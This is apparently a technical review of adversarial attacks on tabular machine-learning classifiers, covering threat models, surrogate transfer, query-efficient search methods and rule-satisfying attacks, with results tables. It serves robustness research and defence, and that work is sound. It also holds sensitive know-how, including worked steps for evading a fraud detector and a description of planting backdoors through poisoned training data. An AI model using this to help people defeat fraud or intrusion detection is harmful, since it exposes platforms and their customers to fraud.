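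If the target uses a commercial detector, the attacker can also buy a copy and test it without limit, provided they know which product it is and can imitate the target's network. But the vendor holds the training data, so the attacker would have to break into the vendor's systems to steal them. When an organisation builds its own detector, the data are somewhere in its own network, but there is no copy for sale. The target's use of a commercial product therefore makes feedback easier to get and the data harder to steal, and a single scale of attacker knowledge can't represent both effects.

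One paper rates an attack as most realistic when the attacker changes real traffic with partial knowledge of the features, no feedback and no access to the training data. Its survey, which runs to March 2021, has 39 entries, and in 17 of them the attacker knows both the full feature set and the full model. Only five entries involve changing real traffic, and only one meets all the conditions for the most realistic attack. In that one, Aiken and Scott-Hayward lowered a detection rate from 99.9% to 70% by altering the contents of packets.

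Two of these powers, writing to the training data and changing real traffic, are capabilities, not knowledge. The list also doesn't include knowledge of domain rules as a separate item. This omission matters less when the attacker changes real traffic, because a network can't carry an impossible packet. But an attacker who edits the feature vector directly has to know such rules, for example that a TCP packet can't be larger than 64 kilobytes.

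These judgements don't necessarily hold in other fields. A fraudster usually finds out within seconds whether a payment has gone through, so feedback that an intruder rarely gets may be routine in fraud.

### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker who can't inspect the target model can collect labelled records, train a surrogate model on them, attack the surrogate with full access, and submit the resulting records to the target. This works when the two models make similar mistakes. Scenarios C to E all use this method, and the choice of surrogate matters a great deal. In C1 on web addresses, RLN's accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 63.0% across surrogates and repeated runs.

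*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* tests how well attacks transfer between neural networks and tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The attacker uses CAA and knows the domain rules. The table gives the percentage of loans in the attacked class that each target model still classified correctly. Where the surrogate and the target are the same, the attack was direct.

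| Surrogate | Target: RLN | Target: VIME | Target: random forest | Target: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 68.1 | 67.1 | 64.6 | 67.9 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 7.9 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| VIME | 7.6 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Random forest | 40.3 | 53.4 | 27.5 | 42.1 |
| XGBoost | 30.3 | 50.7 | 39.2 | 10.3 |

Attacks prepared on these neural networks transfer well to the trees, but transfer in the other direction is much weaker. This may be because a small change that moves a value just across a threshold can flip a tree's prediction but hardly affects a network.

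The random forest results are more surprising, because an attacker with a good surrogate did better than one with direct access to the target. A direct attack left 27.5% of the forest's predictions correct, but an attack prepared on the surrogate, VIME, left only 6.5%. Tree ensembles have no useful gradients, so the direct attack had to rely on the evolutionary search alone.

Transfer was weaker on the other datasets. For web addresses, attacks prepared on RLN lowered the random forest's accuracy from 95.9% to 76.3%. On WIDS, a dataset about the survival of intensive-care patients, they lowered it only from 49.3% to 46.9%, but attacks prepared on TabNet, another neural network, lowered it to 11.9%. An attacker who can't test several surrogates against the target has no obvious way to know which one will work.

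### Pretrained models as targets and as surrogates

The study's pretrained targets, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, are foundation models trained on large amounts of synthetic data. Their context, the labelled rows supplied with each new row, holds up to 10,000 rows. Anyone can download the models' weights, so the context is the main thing a defender can keep secret.

The same study attacked both models with full knowledge of the weights and the context. Each cell gives the accuracy on the attacked class before and after the attack. STG is the most robust neural network.

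| Model | Loans | Web addresses | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 / 9.0 | 97.1 / 25.2 | 70.7 / 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 / 10.2 | 96.7 / 20.2 | 75.5 / 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 / 10.3 | 97.4 / 16.3 | 80.4 / 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 / 27.5 | 95.9 / 48.3 | 49.3 / 11.0 |
| STG | 66.0 / 52.6 | 93.3 / 56.9 | 77.6 / 63.6 |

The foundation models were significantly more vulnerable than STG, but they did about as well as XGBoost, and on loans they did better than the other four neural networks. The paper's conclusion, however, describes them as significantly more vulnerable than specialised models.

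How much an attacker benefits from knowing the context depends on the dataset. On loans, an attacker with the exact context reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to about 9%, compared with 32.6% for an attacker with 10,000 other rows from the same training set and 46.0% for one with a tenth of the context. (The paper's text describes the other rows as more effective than the exact context on loans, which contradicts its figures.) On the intensive-care data, the same three attackers reduced accuracy to 30.8%, 35.4% and 36.9%, so hiding the context gave very little protection.

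Hiding the context can also fail to stop an attacker who uses a different surrogate. On loan data, attacks prepared on VIME reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did.

An attacker who uses one of the foundation models as a surrogate doesn't have to train a model. On the intensive-care data, the foundation models were the best surrogates against XGBoost, reducing its accuracy to about 57%, compared with 60.8% for the next best. On the loan data, they were much worse than the neural networks in the earlier table. TabPFNv2 reduced XGBoost's accuracy to 32.7%, while VIME reduced it to 10.2%.

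The context is also useful for defence. Replacing context rows with attacked versions that kept their correct labels raised TabPFNv2's accuracy on loans under attack from 9.0% to 41.2%. Adversarially training the weights raised it only to 12.0%.

### Knowledge and influence before training

In the white-box version of *CatBack*, the backdoor attack described earlier, the attacker knows the victim's model and may also control its training. In the black-box version, the attacker knows nothing about the architecture and has no control over training. But in both versions the attacker has full access to the training data and can insert records with false labels. By the standards of Apruzzese and colleagues, even the black-box attacker has one of the least realistic powers. Such access is more plausible when a company outsources training or uses data from a source it doesn't control.

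The attack needs to follow gradients through categorical features, so it first converts each category to a number based on how often it occurs. If $c$ is the count of a category and $c_{\max}$ is the count of the most common one, the number is

$$r=\frac{c_{\max}-c}{c_{\max}-1}$$

The most common category becomes 0, and a category that occurs only once becomes 1. Suppose 600 transactions use a free email address, 200 a corporate one and 200 a disposable one. Free becomes 0, and the other two become 400/599, or about 0.668. To break the tie, the method puts tied categories in a fixed order, such as alphabetical, and adds a small step to the later ones. Here the step is 0.01, so disposable becomes about 0.678. A lookup table converts the numbers back into categories.

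The attacker then trains a model on the converted data and selects the records from other classes that the model places closest to the target class. The attacker uses these records to compute a single set of changes to add to any record, keeping each feature within its normal range. The same changes produce different values in different records, so a defender has no fixed pattern to look for. Finally, the attacker plants some altered records labelled as the target class and converts everything back to the original categories. The attack works with any encoding the victim uses, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one it is.

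Corporate and disposable addresses end up close together only because they are equally common. This would make their closeness a poor basis for an evasion attack, but it matters less for a backdoor, because the model learns how to respond from the planted records.

*CatBack* reports success rates of up to 100% for both versions of its attack, and close to 100% in most tests, across five datasets and four models. The attack also worked on Vertex AI, Google's commercial machine-learning service. Even in the conditions least favourable to the attacker, it evaded Spectral Signatures, a method for finding poisoned training records, in over 78% of cases.

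These rates aren't comparable with those of evasion attacks, because the attacker helped shape the model. The mutability mask still matters at prediction time, because a fraudster who can't change the account type may be unable to present a trigger that includes it.

### Whether to assume a fully informed attacker

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The same caution seems reasonable for classifiers, since employees leave, files leak, and the Chrome case shows how much outsiders can learn from feedback alone. A classifier is in some ways harder to protect than a cipher because it has no key to replace. After a leak, the defender can train a new model on the same data, but attacks on the old one may well transfer to it.

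*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* assumes a fully informed attacker because a defence that holds in the hardest case should do at least as well in easier ones. The paper acknowledges that this case may not represent most practical attacks.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that unrealistic threat models lead defenders to spend money on the wrong problems, and may persuade them that no detector based on machine learning is reliable. A defender might reject VIME, for example, because its accuracy on the botnet data fell to 40.8% against an attacker with full knowledge, although none of the surrogate attacks on that data affected it. An intruder who has taken control of the detector also has more direct ways to do damage than disguising traffic.

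However, their ranking of what is realistic is based on reasoning about how organisations install and protect detectors, not on a count of what real attackers knew. The ranking is useful for deciding what to fix first, but it is weak grounds for ruling out an attack.

It is safer to test against an attacker with full knowledge first and use the restricted scenarios to set priorities. But giving the attacker the model's weights doesn't guarantee a worst-case test. On loans, an attacker with full access to RLN but no domain rules left the model's accuracy at 54.2%, when its true accuracy under attack was close to zero. Direct access to the random forest also produced a weaker attack than a surrogate did. A worst-case test should therefore include the domain rules and attacks transferred from other models.

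Domain rules are also hard to keep secret. One of the loan rules is that the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts, which anyone applying for a loan could work out.

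## How attacks search with different access to the model

An attacker who knows which edits are possible still has to find a combination that works. How they search depends on whether they can get confidence scores, gradients or only the predicted class from the model. The 20-event intrusion logs are useful for comparing these options because several papers attack them with different kinds of access. Each event has 1,103 candidates, so the attacker has 22,060 single edits to choose from.

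### Searching with scores

With score access, the attacker submits a changed record and reads the model's confidence in each class. The attacker then computes the margin, which is the confidence in the strongest wrong class minus the confidence in the correct one. The margin lies between −1 and 1, and the attack succeeds once it reaches 0. The attacker can also use it to compare failed attempts, since a margin of −0.1 is closer to success than one of −0.6.

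Forward stepwise greedy search (FSGS) uses the margin to build an attack one feature at a time. Orsini, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvCat*, describe these steps:

1. Start with the original record and an empty set of changed features.
2. Try every category of every feature outside the set, combining each one with every subset of the edits already chosen.
3. Add the feature that gives the highest margin.
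4. Repeat until the margin reaches 0 or the attacker runs out of edits or time.

The subsets in the second step are there because an early edit may become useless once later ones are in place, and the search can then drop it. They also make the method expensive, since each feature added to the set doubles the number of subsets. With $n$ features, $m$ categories per feature and $t$ features already in the set, the number of queries is

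$$\sum_{t}(n-t)\,m\,2^{t}$$

For the intrusion logs, this gives the following totals:

| Round | Queries in this round | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22,060 | 22,060 |
| 2 | 41,914 | 63,974 |
| 3 | 79,416 | 143,390 |
| 4 | 150,008 | 293,398 |
| 5 | 282,368 | 575,766 |

Stochastic greedy search (SGS) reduces the number of queries by testing only $r$ randomly chosen features in each round. With five of the 20 log positions tested per round, five rounds take 170,965 queries. The number of queries still doubles every round, and the search may never test the position that matters.

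The third method borrows from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to decide which of several slot machines to play without knowing how much each one pays. Here each feature is a machine, and the reward for changing it is the model's confidence in a wrong class. The attacker first tests every feature once, then repeatedly changes the feature with the highest upper confidence bound:

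$$\hat\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{2T_i}}$$

The first term is the average reward from feature $i$ so far. The second is a bonus for features the attacker has rarely tried, where $T_i$ is the number of tries, $t$ is the number of rounds and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose $t$ is 10 and $\alpha$ is 2. A feature with an average reward of 0.40 after eight tries gets a value of 0.94, while one with an average of 0.15 after two tries gets 1.22, so the attacker tries the second feature next.

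The bandit search never revisits combinations of earlier edits, so it needs $n \cdot m+T$ queries for $T$ rounds. Five rounds on the logs take 22,065 queries, compared with 575,766 for FSGS. Almost all of the 22,065 come from the first pass through the single edits, which FSGS also makes, so the bandit search saves queries only on records that need more than one edit.

### What greedy search can guarantee

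Greedy search evaluates only the next edit, so its success depends on how edits combine. It finds the best attack on the original fraud detector, where the points add up.

Suppose instead that the detector scores email and device together, adding 4 points unless the customer has both a real phone and an email address that isn't disposable. The fraudster's record still scores 8 points, with 3 for the new account, 4 for the email and device, and 1 for the country. The fraudster can change up to two of email, device and country.

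A free email address alone leaves the score at 8, and so does a real phone. Changing the country lowers it to 7, so greedy search makes that change first. Neither of the other edits then lowers the score further, and the detector still flags the record after two rounds. A free address and a real phone together would lower the score to 4, but a search that stops after two rounds misses this pair. A third round would find it, because FSGS could then drop the change of country.

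The mathematical property that rules out such cases is submodularity, or diminishing returns. An objective is submodular if an edit never helps more when other edits are already in place than it does on its own. Weak submodularity allows some violations and measures how bad they are. If $g(S)$ is the best result from changing only features in the set $S$, the submodularity ratio is

$$\gamma=\min_{S,A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\left[g(S\cup\{a\})-g(S)\right]}{g(S\cup A)-g(S)}$$

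The numerator adds up what the edits in $A$ achieve separately, and the denominator is what they achieve together. In the example, a free address and a real phone achieve 0 separately and 4 together, so the ratio is 0. In the original detector, the same two edits achieve 1 + 2 separately and 3 together, so the ratio is 1.

Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, use a classic result about greedy search. If the objective is submodular and extra options never make the result worse, greedy search achieves at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. For a weakly submodular objective with submodularity ratio $\gamma$, the guaranteed share is $1-e^{-\gamma}$, which approaches 0 as $\gamma$ does.

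Orsini and colleagues apply this guarantee to the margin. Their bound for FSGS is

$$|m_{\text{greedy}}|\le e^{-\gamma}+(1-e^{-\gamma})\,|m_{\text{best}}|$$

where $m_{\text{best}}$ is the best margin within the budget. Suppose the ratio is 1, and the best record lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its margin is 0 and it counts as an evasion. The bound then allows greedy search to stop at a margin of $-e^{-1}$, or −0.37. With two classes, this means that the model is still 68% confident in the correct class, although an evading record exists. The corresponding bound for SGS allows a margin as low as −0.75.

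The 0.37 comes from measuring progress from a margin of −1, where the model is completely confident in the correct class. Reaching the boundary is a gain of 1, and greedy search is guaranteed only 0.63 of that gain, which can leave it 0.37 short. The guarantee ensures an evasion only if the best record has a margin of at least 0.58, which means 79% confidence in the wrong class. With a ratio of 0.5, greedy search could stop at −0.61 even if the best record lies on the boundary.

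These are worst cases, but greedy search also misses evasions in practice. Xu and colleagues ran two attacks on the logs. Both choose the same positions by testing each possible edit on its own. One then tries every combination of categories at those positions, while the other fixes the categories one position at a time. With two edits, the first succeeded on 81.2% of records and the second on 71.3%. So for about 10% of the logs, an evading record existed but the greedy attack missed it. This greedy attack is simpler than FSGS, which also reconsiders earlier edits. Still, a failed greedy attack doesn't prove that a record is safe, even when the conditions for the guarantee hold.

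The conditions for these guarantees are also restrictive. Lei and colleagues prove submodularity for two simplified text classifiers, a convolutional network without dropout or softmax layers and a recurrent network with one-dimensional hidden units. Orsini and colleagues need only weak submodularity, but they assume the classifier is smooth. Decision trees aren't smooth, because their output jumps at each threshold, so this guarantee doesn't cover the tree ensembles common in fraud detection.

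### Using gradients to choose what to test

An attacker with white-box access can avoid testing most edits. One-hot columns are either 0 or 1, but the attacker can treat them as continuous and calculate how a small increase in each one would change the output. A single backward pass through a neural network gives these gradients for all 22,060 combinations of position and event.

If the classifier were linear, its gradients would be enough to find the best attack. Lei and colleagues show that, with a linear approximation, the attack can give each feature a weight and choose the features with the largest weights. But a gradient describes the effect of a small change, and replacing a category is a large one. In Xu and colleagues' tests with a budget of one edit, choosing the log position by its gradient succeeded 41.5% of the time, compared with 66.1% when the attack tested every possible edit.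 Gradients are therefore more useful for making a shortlist than for choosing the final edits.

*Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) presents *OMPGS*, a method that makes such a shortlist for greedy search. It is named after orthogonal matching pursuit, a technique for choosing a few useful variables from many. For each subset of the edits chosen so far, the attacker calculates the gradient, shortlists the $L$ edits with the largest values, and runs the model on each of them. The attacker then adds the best edit to the set. Round $t$ takes about $L\cdot 2^t$ evaluations. This number no longer depends on the number of categories, but it still doubles each round.

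How much the shortlist helps depends on the data. Wang and colleagues gave OMPGS and SGS 60 seconds per record and the same number of candidates per round. On intrusion logs, OMPGS succeeded on 98% of records and SGS on 89% to 91%. On health records, OMPGS again succeeded on 98%, but SGS succeeded on only 10% to 25%, because there are hundreds of thousands of possible changes to diagnosis codes and its random candidates rarely include the few codes that matter.

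The same experiments show that a model can become easier to attack when its objective becomes submodular. Wang and colleagues trained a version of the log classifier with only positive parameters, which guarantees submodularity. Accuracy on unmodified logs fell from 96.0% to 88.7%. With two candidates per round, OMPGS needed an average of 1.01 edits against this version and 2.12 against the ordinary one.

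FEAT, the attack that Bao and colleagues used on the logs, combines gradients with bandit search:

1. Calculate the gradient for the current record and keep the $L$ features with the largest values.
2. Test each of these features to get its initial reward.
3. Run a few rounds of bandit search among them, changing one feature in each round.
4. Recalculate the gradient and start again with a new shortlist.

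Its exploration bonus also accounts for how much a feature's rewards have varied. On the logs, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 2, which enlarges the bonus, increased FEAT's success rate from 81% to 92% of records and cut the average number of queries from 352 to 113. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 shrinks the bonus but doesn't remove it. Bao and colleagues give conflicting advice on when to recalculate the gradient. In the main text, they recommend doing so after a number of rounds equal to a third of the edit budget, but in the appendix they say that 5 or 6 rounds worked best.

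### Why the bandit guarantee is weak

Bandit methods come with a guarantee about regret, the total reward a player loses by not choosing the best machine every time. For FEAT, Bao and colleagues bound the expected regret after $T$ rounds by

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a_l\log T+b_l\right)$$

The coefficients are $a_l=16+8\delta_l^2/\Delta_l$ and $b_l=\alpha\Delta_l/(\alpha-2)$, where $\Delta_l$ is the gap between the best expected reward and feature $l$'s, and $\delta_l^2$ is the variance of feature $l$'s rewards. Because of the logarithm, the attacker wastes a smaller share of the rounds on poor features as the search gets longer.

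The proof assumes that each feature's rewards follow a fixed distribution. But each edit in an attack changes the record, and so changes the likely effect of the next edit. In the modified fraud detector, for example, a real phone doesn't help the attacker until the email address also changes.

Bao and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer measurements instead of a proof. They tracked the ten most sensitive features over several consecutive rounds, and the standard deviation of each feature's reward was less than 1% of its average on all four datasets. This is why FEAT restarts the bandit search so often. The measurements support treating rewards as stable for a few rounds on those features and datasets, but an interaction between two features outside the top ten could go unnoticed.

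The guarantee would be weak even if the rewards were perfectly stable. FEAT's rewards lie between 0 and 2, so the regret over five rounds can't exceed 10. The bound for five rounds includes $16\log 5$, or about 26, for every feature on the shortlist, so it doesn't rule out even the worst possible result. It also requires $\alpha$ to be greater than 2, although the experiments include settings of 0 and 2. Orsini and colleagues quote a similar bound, but they average each feature's reward over all rounds, counting a zero whenever they tried another feature, whereas the standard proof averages only over the rounds in which that feature was chosen.

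An attack can have low regret and still fail, because even choosing the most rewarding feature every time may not move the input across the decision boundary.

### Turning category choices into probabilities

PCAA, by Xu and colleagues, instead searches for a probability distribution over records. For each feature $i$, the attacker keeps a list $\pi_i$ with one probability per category. In the fraud example, the list for device might give a 20% chance of an emulator and an 80% chance of a phone. Unlike a category, a probability can change by a small amount, so the attacker can adjust these lists with the usual gradient methods.

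The aim is a distribution whose records have a high average loss and rarely exceed the edit budget. The number of changed features isn't differentiable, so PCAA replaces it with the cross-entropy between each list and the original category. If a feature keeps its original category with probability $p$, this measure is $-\log p$:

| Chance of keeping the category | Expected edits | Cross-entropy |
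|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 4.61 |

The cross-entropy is never smaller than the expected number of edits, so limiting its sum to $\zeta$ also limits that number. But the cross-entropy penalises near-certain changes much more than uncertain ones, and $\zeta$ can't be converted exactly into an edit budget. Xu and colleagues therefore run the attack with several values of $\zeta$ and check the number of edits afterwards.

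Drawing a category at random would also interrupt the gradient, because a draw jumps from one category to another. PCAA uses a standard workaround called Gumbel-Softmax, which draws a smooth approximation instead:

$$x'_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left((\log\pi_{ij}+g_j)/\tau\right)}{\sum_{k}\exp\left((\log\pi_{ik}+g_k)/\tau\right)}$$

The $g_j$ are random noise, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to a one-hot vector. Without the noise, probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 give (0.2, 0.8) at a temperature of 1 and about (0.06, 0.94) at 0.5. The attacker averages the gradient over several such draws, moves the probabilities in the direction that raises the loss, and repeats. The intermediate vectors aren't valid records, so at the end the attacker draws 100 ordinary records from the distribution and succeeds if any of them evades the model within the edit budget.

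The number of gradient steps doesn't depend on the number of features, the number of categories or the budget. This table compares PCAA with the search attacks on the intrusion logs. The percentages are success rates, and a dash means a run took more than ten hours.

| Attack | Access | One edit | Two edits | Five edits | Seconds at five edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test positions, then try all combinations | scores | 66.1% | 81.2% | – | – |
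| Test positions, then choose greedily | scores | 66.1% | 71.3% | 91.2% | 43.2 |
| Rank positions by gradient, then choose greedily | gradients | 41.5% | 63.7% | 82.4% | 4.6 |
| PCAA | gradients | 67.6% | 80.5% | 96.6% | 14.6 |

PCAA's lead with one edit looks odd, because the exhaustive attack already tests all single edits. The gap is wider on a set of news articles, at 46.3% for PCAA against 41.2% for the exhaustive attack. The lead may come from how each attack's success is counted. The exhaustive attack keeps only the record with the highest loss, which doesn't always change the prediction when there are three or more classes. PCAA succeeds if any of its samples changes the prediction. Its small advantages over exhaustive search are therefore not evidence that it finds more damaging edits.

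The relaxation is also unnecessary when there are few categories. On gene sequences with five possible values per position, trying all combinations at up to three positions was faster than PCAA and about equally successful. With five edits, the two had similar success rates (92.6% and 92.9%), but exhaustive search took 8.3 seconds and PCAA took 3.0.

PCAA's main advantage for a defender is that it can attack many records at once, which makes it practical to generate attacks throughout training. Xu and colleagues used it to train a news classifier. The error rate under the exhaustive attack fell from 83.1% to 50.7%, while error on unmodified articles rose from 8.7% to 14.6%. Under PCAA, the trained classifier's error rate was 49.5%, so testing with PCAA alone would have slightly overstated the classifier's robustness.

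### The price of having only scores

Bao and colleagues used the intrusion logs to compare attacks with different access to the model, allowing at most five edits and 1,000 seconds per record. FEAT-B is a version of FEAT that shortlists features at random, so it needs only the model's scores. GradAttack is Lei and colleagues' gradient-guided method.

| Attack | Access | Success rate | Queries per record | Seconds per record |
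|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGS | scores | 80% | 37,000 | 136 |
| FEAT-B | scores | 74% | 2,500 | 19.5 |
| GradAttack | gradients | 59% | 2,100 | 21.2 |
| OMPGS | gradients | 77% | 127 | 1.99 |
| FEAT | gradients | 92% | 111 | 0.28 |

In these figures, FEAT's success rate falls by 18 percentage points without access to gradients, and it makes more than 20 times as many queries. But the query column includes only evaluations of the model's confidence, not gradient calculations. OMPGS and FEAT make similar numbers of queries, yet OMPGS takes seven times as long, mainly because it calculates more gradients.

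Queries are also easier to detect when the attacker lacks a copy of the model. With a copy, the attacker can run 111 evaluations privately in a fraction of a second. An attacker who has only scores may have to submit 2,500 suspicious records to a live system, where the defender can count them and block the account.

FEAT's count of 111 queries is hard to reconcile with its published complexity of $(L\cdot m+\tau)\cdot T$, where $\tau$ is the number of bandit rounds between gradient calculations. Testing every event at just one log position would take 1,103 queries. The program may use the gradient to shortlist events as well as positions, or the count may leave out some evaluations. Anyone using the count to set a query limit should measure it again first.

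FSGS's 80% success rate may partly reflect the time limit. At the average speed in the table, 1,000 seconds allow about 272,000 queries, which isn't quite enough for four rounds. But with a budget of six edits, FSGS made nearly twice as many queries in less than half the time, so the published running times can't establish whether the limit lowered the success rate. Wang and colleagues gave FSGS up to an hour per record, and it succeeded on every log with an average of one edit. Their classifier predicts the intruder's next action instead of the threat level, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they show that the method can exceed 80%.

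An attacker who sees only the model's scores but can make many queries can do nearly as well as one with gradients. The greedy attack in Xu and colleagues' comparison, which uses only scores, reached 91.2% with five edits, about five points below PCAA. By their complexity formula, it would need roughly 27,600 queries per record. If nobody limits queries, the main disadvantage of lacking gradients on these logs is therefore the number of queries needed.

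How much the gradient saves depends on whether a few features dominate the prediction. These are the results for FEAT-B and FEAT on three datasets:

| Data and edit budget | FEAT-B: success, queries | FEAT: success, queries |
|---|---|---|
| Health records, 6 edits | 94%, 7,108 | 94%, 20 |
| Intrusion logs, 5 edits | 74%, 2,500 | 92%, 111 |
| Malware signatures, 14 edits | 87%, 9,959 | 91%, 5,923 |

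In the logs, changing position 19 shifts the model's confidence by more than 0.5 on average, while no other position reaches 0.2. An attacker who can use gradients to find position 19 avoids most of the search. In the malware data, the average effect of each of the 5,000 signatures lies between 0.435 and 0.502, so a random shortlist works nearly as well as one calculated from gradients, and hiding the gradients does little to protect the model.

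### Searching with labels only

An attacker with label-only access can't see how close a transaction is to the detection threshold. Under the original points and the fraudster's real limits, a free email address or a change of country lowers the score to 7, and a real phone lowers it to 6. An attacker who could see these scores would start with the phone, but one who sees only labels finds the transaction flagged all three times and can't tell which edit came closest to avoiding detection.

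FSGS, bandit search and FEAT all rank edits by their scores, so none of them works without changes when the attacker sees only the model's label. The attacker can still test all single edits, which would find any one-edit evasion in the logs within 22,060 queries. If none exists, the attacker has no score to guide the choice among 230 million pairs of edits. Bao and colleagues leave label-only attacks to future work, as do Orsini and colleagues.

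One way round the problem is to work backwards from a record that the model already accepts. Suppose the fraudster finds that the platform accepts a new account with a free address, a real phone and country B, which scores 4. The fraudster then restores the original values one at a time:

1. Restoring country A raises the score to 5. The platform accepts the transaction, so the fraudster keeps this change.
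2. Restoring the disposable address raises the score to 6. The platform flags the transaction, so the fraudster goes back to the free address.
3. Restoring the emulator raises the score to 7, so the fraudster goes back to the phone.

The fraudster evades the model with two edits and never sees a score. For the logs, one such pass would take at most 20 queries. The hard part is finding an accepted record to start from that the attacker can produce. The pass guarantees only that no single remaining edit can be undone without losing the evasion. A different set of edits might be smaller, and the one the attacker finds may exceed the budget. HopSkipJumpAttack also works back from the far side of the decision boundary, but it moves through continuous space, so it put impossible values into one-hot columns in Silva and colleagues' tests.

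*Boundary on the Table* proposes a label-only attack for tables. The attack ranks features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction. It then changes the most influential features by a fixed step for up to ten iterations and checks the predicted label. The paper reports success rates above 90% with few queries per record, which would make label-only access almost as useful to an attacker as gradients. But a fixed step suits an amount or an age better than a card type, which has no order to step along, so the result is weak evidence about purely categorical records. SHAP also normally needs many evaluations of a model, and a fair query count would include any the attacker makes on the target.

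Labels are more useful to an attacker who also has a surrogate. Dyrmishi and colleagues describe hybrid attacks, in which the attacker prepares a record on the surrogate and then adjusts it using feedback from the target. The attacker can run FEAT or PCAA on the surrogate and use the target's labels only to check the results.

Hiding scores gives a defender only limited protection. Bao and colleagues suggest that adding noise to the scores, for example through differential privacy, may help against attacks such as FEAT. Noise makes the search harder, but neither noise nor returning only labels removes the records that evade the model.

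## Which changed records are valid and within the attacker's reach

A search may return a record that evades the model but nobody could submit. A changed record has to pass five tests to count as a real attack. The examples below use the fraudster from earlier sections, with a few extra fields.

| Test | A changed record that fails it |
|---|---|
| Every field has a legal value | The one-hot column for "phone" contains 0.5 |
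| The attacker can make the changes | The new account becomes an established one |
| The fields are consistent with each other | A new account has a corporate email address |
| The record looks plausible to a reviewer | The browser language is one that hardly anyone in the billing country speaks |
| The attacker still gets what they want | The goods go to the real cardholder's address |

The feasible set $F(x)$ covers the first three tests. The other two depend on who looks at the record and what the attacker wants from it, so a threat model has to include them separately.

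The first test is the easiest to apply, because the model's builder already knows the categories and their encoding. But many datasets treat "unknown" as a category, so if a form lets people leave a field blank, an attacker may be able to change that field to "unknown" whatever its true value.

### Rules written by hand

Rules that link fields are harder to obtain. In the review by Dyrmishi and colleagues, 28 of the 53 studies consider such rules, and 19 of those enforce them explicitly. Fourteen of the 19 use rules that people wrote from domain knowledge, and the other five extract rules from data. Some studies instead use a generative model to learn the rules implicitly, but the review cites a finding that up to 99% of the records such models generate can break the rules.

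Handwritten rules can also be wrong. Ben-Tov and colleagues take several from earlier work on a bank's marketing data, where a model predicts whether a client will buy a service:

- If nobody contacted the client in the previous campaign, the outcome of that campaign is "unknown".
- If the client is a student, they are single and no older than 35.
- If the client works in administration, their education is "secondary".

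The first rule holds by logic. The second holds for 99.8% of the records, so a few genuine clients break it. The third has no exceptions in the data, but a university graduate could work in administration, so the rule describes these clients and doesn't limit what an attacker could submit.

### How denial constraints work

CaFA, the attack by Ben-Tov and colleagues, extracts its rules automatically, in a form that database researchers call denial constraints. A denial constraint lists comparisons that can't all be true of the same pair of records:

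$$\forall x,x'\quad \neg\,(p_1\wedge p_2\wedge\dots\wedge p_r)$$

Each $p$ compares a feature of $x$ with a feature of $x'$. Numerical features allow comparisons such as "less than", but categorical features allow only "equal" and "not equal". For the bank data, one possible constraint is that no two clients have the same number of earlier contacts but different outcomes:

$$\neg\,(x.\text{contacts}=x'.\text{contacts}\;\wedge\;x.\text{outcome}\neq x'.\text{outcome})$$

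This is false in general, because two clients whom the bank called twice may have responded differently. But suppose $x'$ is a particular client whom nobody contacted and whose outcome is "unknown". The constraint then requires every other client with no contacts to have the outcome "unknown", which is the first handwritten rule. CaFA uses its constraints this way, with the attacked record as $x$ and a record from the training data as $x'$.

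To find constraints, CaFA runs the program FastADC on the training data and keeps those that at most 1% of record pairs violate. It tolerates some violations because a single malformed record could otherwise eliminate a useful constraint. Suppose the bank never contacted 800 of 1,000 clients. The other 200 form 4% of all pairs of clients. If a quarter of those pairs have the same number of contacts, and half of that quarter have different outcomes, then 0.5% of all pairs violate the constraint, and CaFA keeps it.

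The rule that corporate addresses require established accounts has the same form: no two customers have the same kind of email address but different account types. If $x'$ is an established customer with a corporate address, this constraint gives exactly that rule. But suppose 600 of 1,000 customers use free addresses, 200 use disposable ones and 200 use corporate ones, and half of the customers in the first two groups have new accounts. About 20% of pairs then violate the constraint, so FastADC discards it and can miss the rule about corporate addresses, even though that rule has no exceptions. FastADC might keep a longer constraint that also compares other features, but that constraint would apply to fewer records.

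FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of possible comparisons, so CaFA compares each feature only with the same feature in the other record. Checking every constraint against every training record would also take too long. For the bank data, 5,000 constraints and about 39,000 training records would require nearly 200 million checks. CaFA therefore ranks the constraints by how short they are, how much of the data supports them and how often records violate them. It keeps the best 5,000, with one training record for each. People still choose the ranking weights after looking at the results.

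### An attack that satisfies mined rules

CaFA first uses gradients to change the record. For each categorical feature, it adds up the gradients of the one-hot columns over successive steps and switches to the category with the highest total, so exactly one column stays active. It then repeats the attack, freezing the least important feature each time, to reduce the number of changes.

If the result breaks a mined rule, CaFA passes it to Z3, a program that solves logical constraints. CaFA lets Z3 change up to half of the features, starting with the least constrained, and Z3 searches for values that satisfy every rule. Z3 doesn't use the classifier's prediction, so the repair may undo the evasion.

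Ben-Tov and colleagues tested the attack on neural networks for three datasets: 10,000 websites that may be phishing, 45,000 bank clients, and 32,500 adults whose income the model classifies. All percentages are of the test records.

| Dataset | Stage | Evades the model | Satisfies the mined rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | before repair | 94.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| | after repair | 63.5 | 93.3 | 58.5 |
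| Bank | before repair | 78.1 | 16.2 | 16.0 |
| | after repair | 44.7 | 66.4 | 27.3 |
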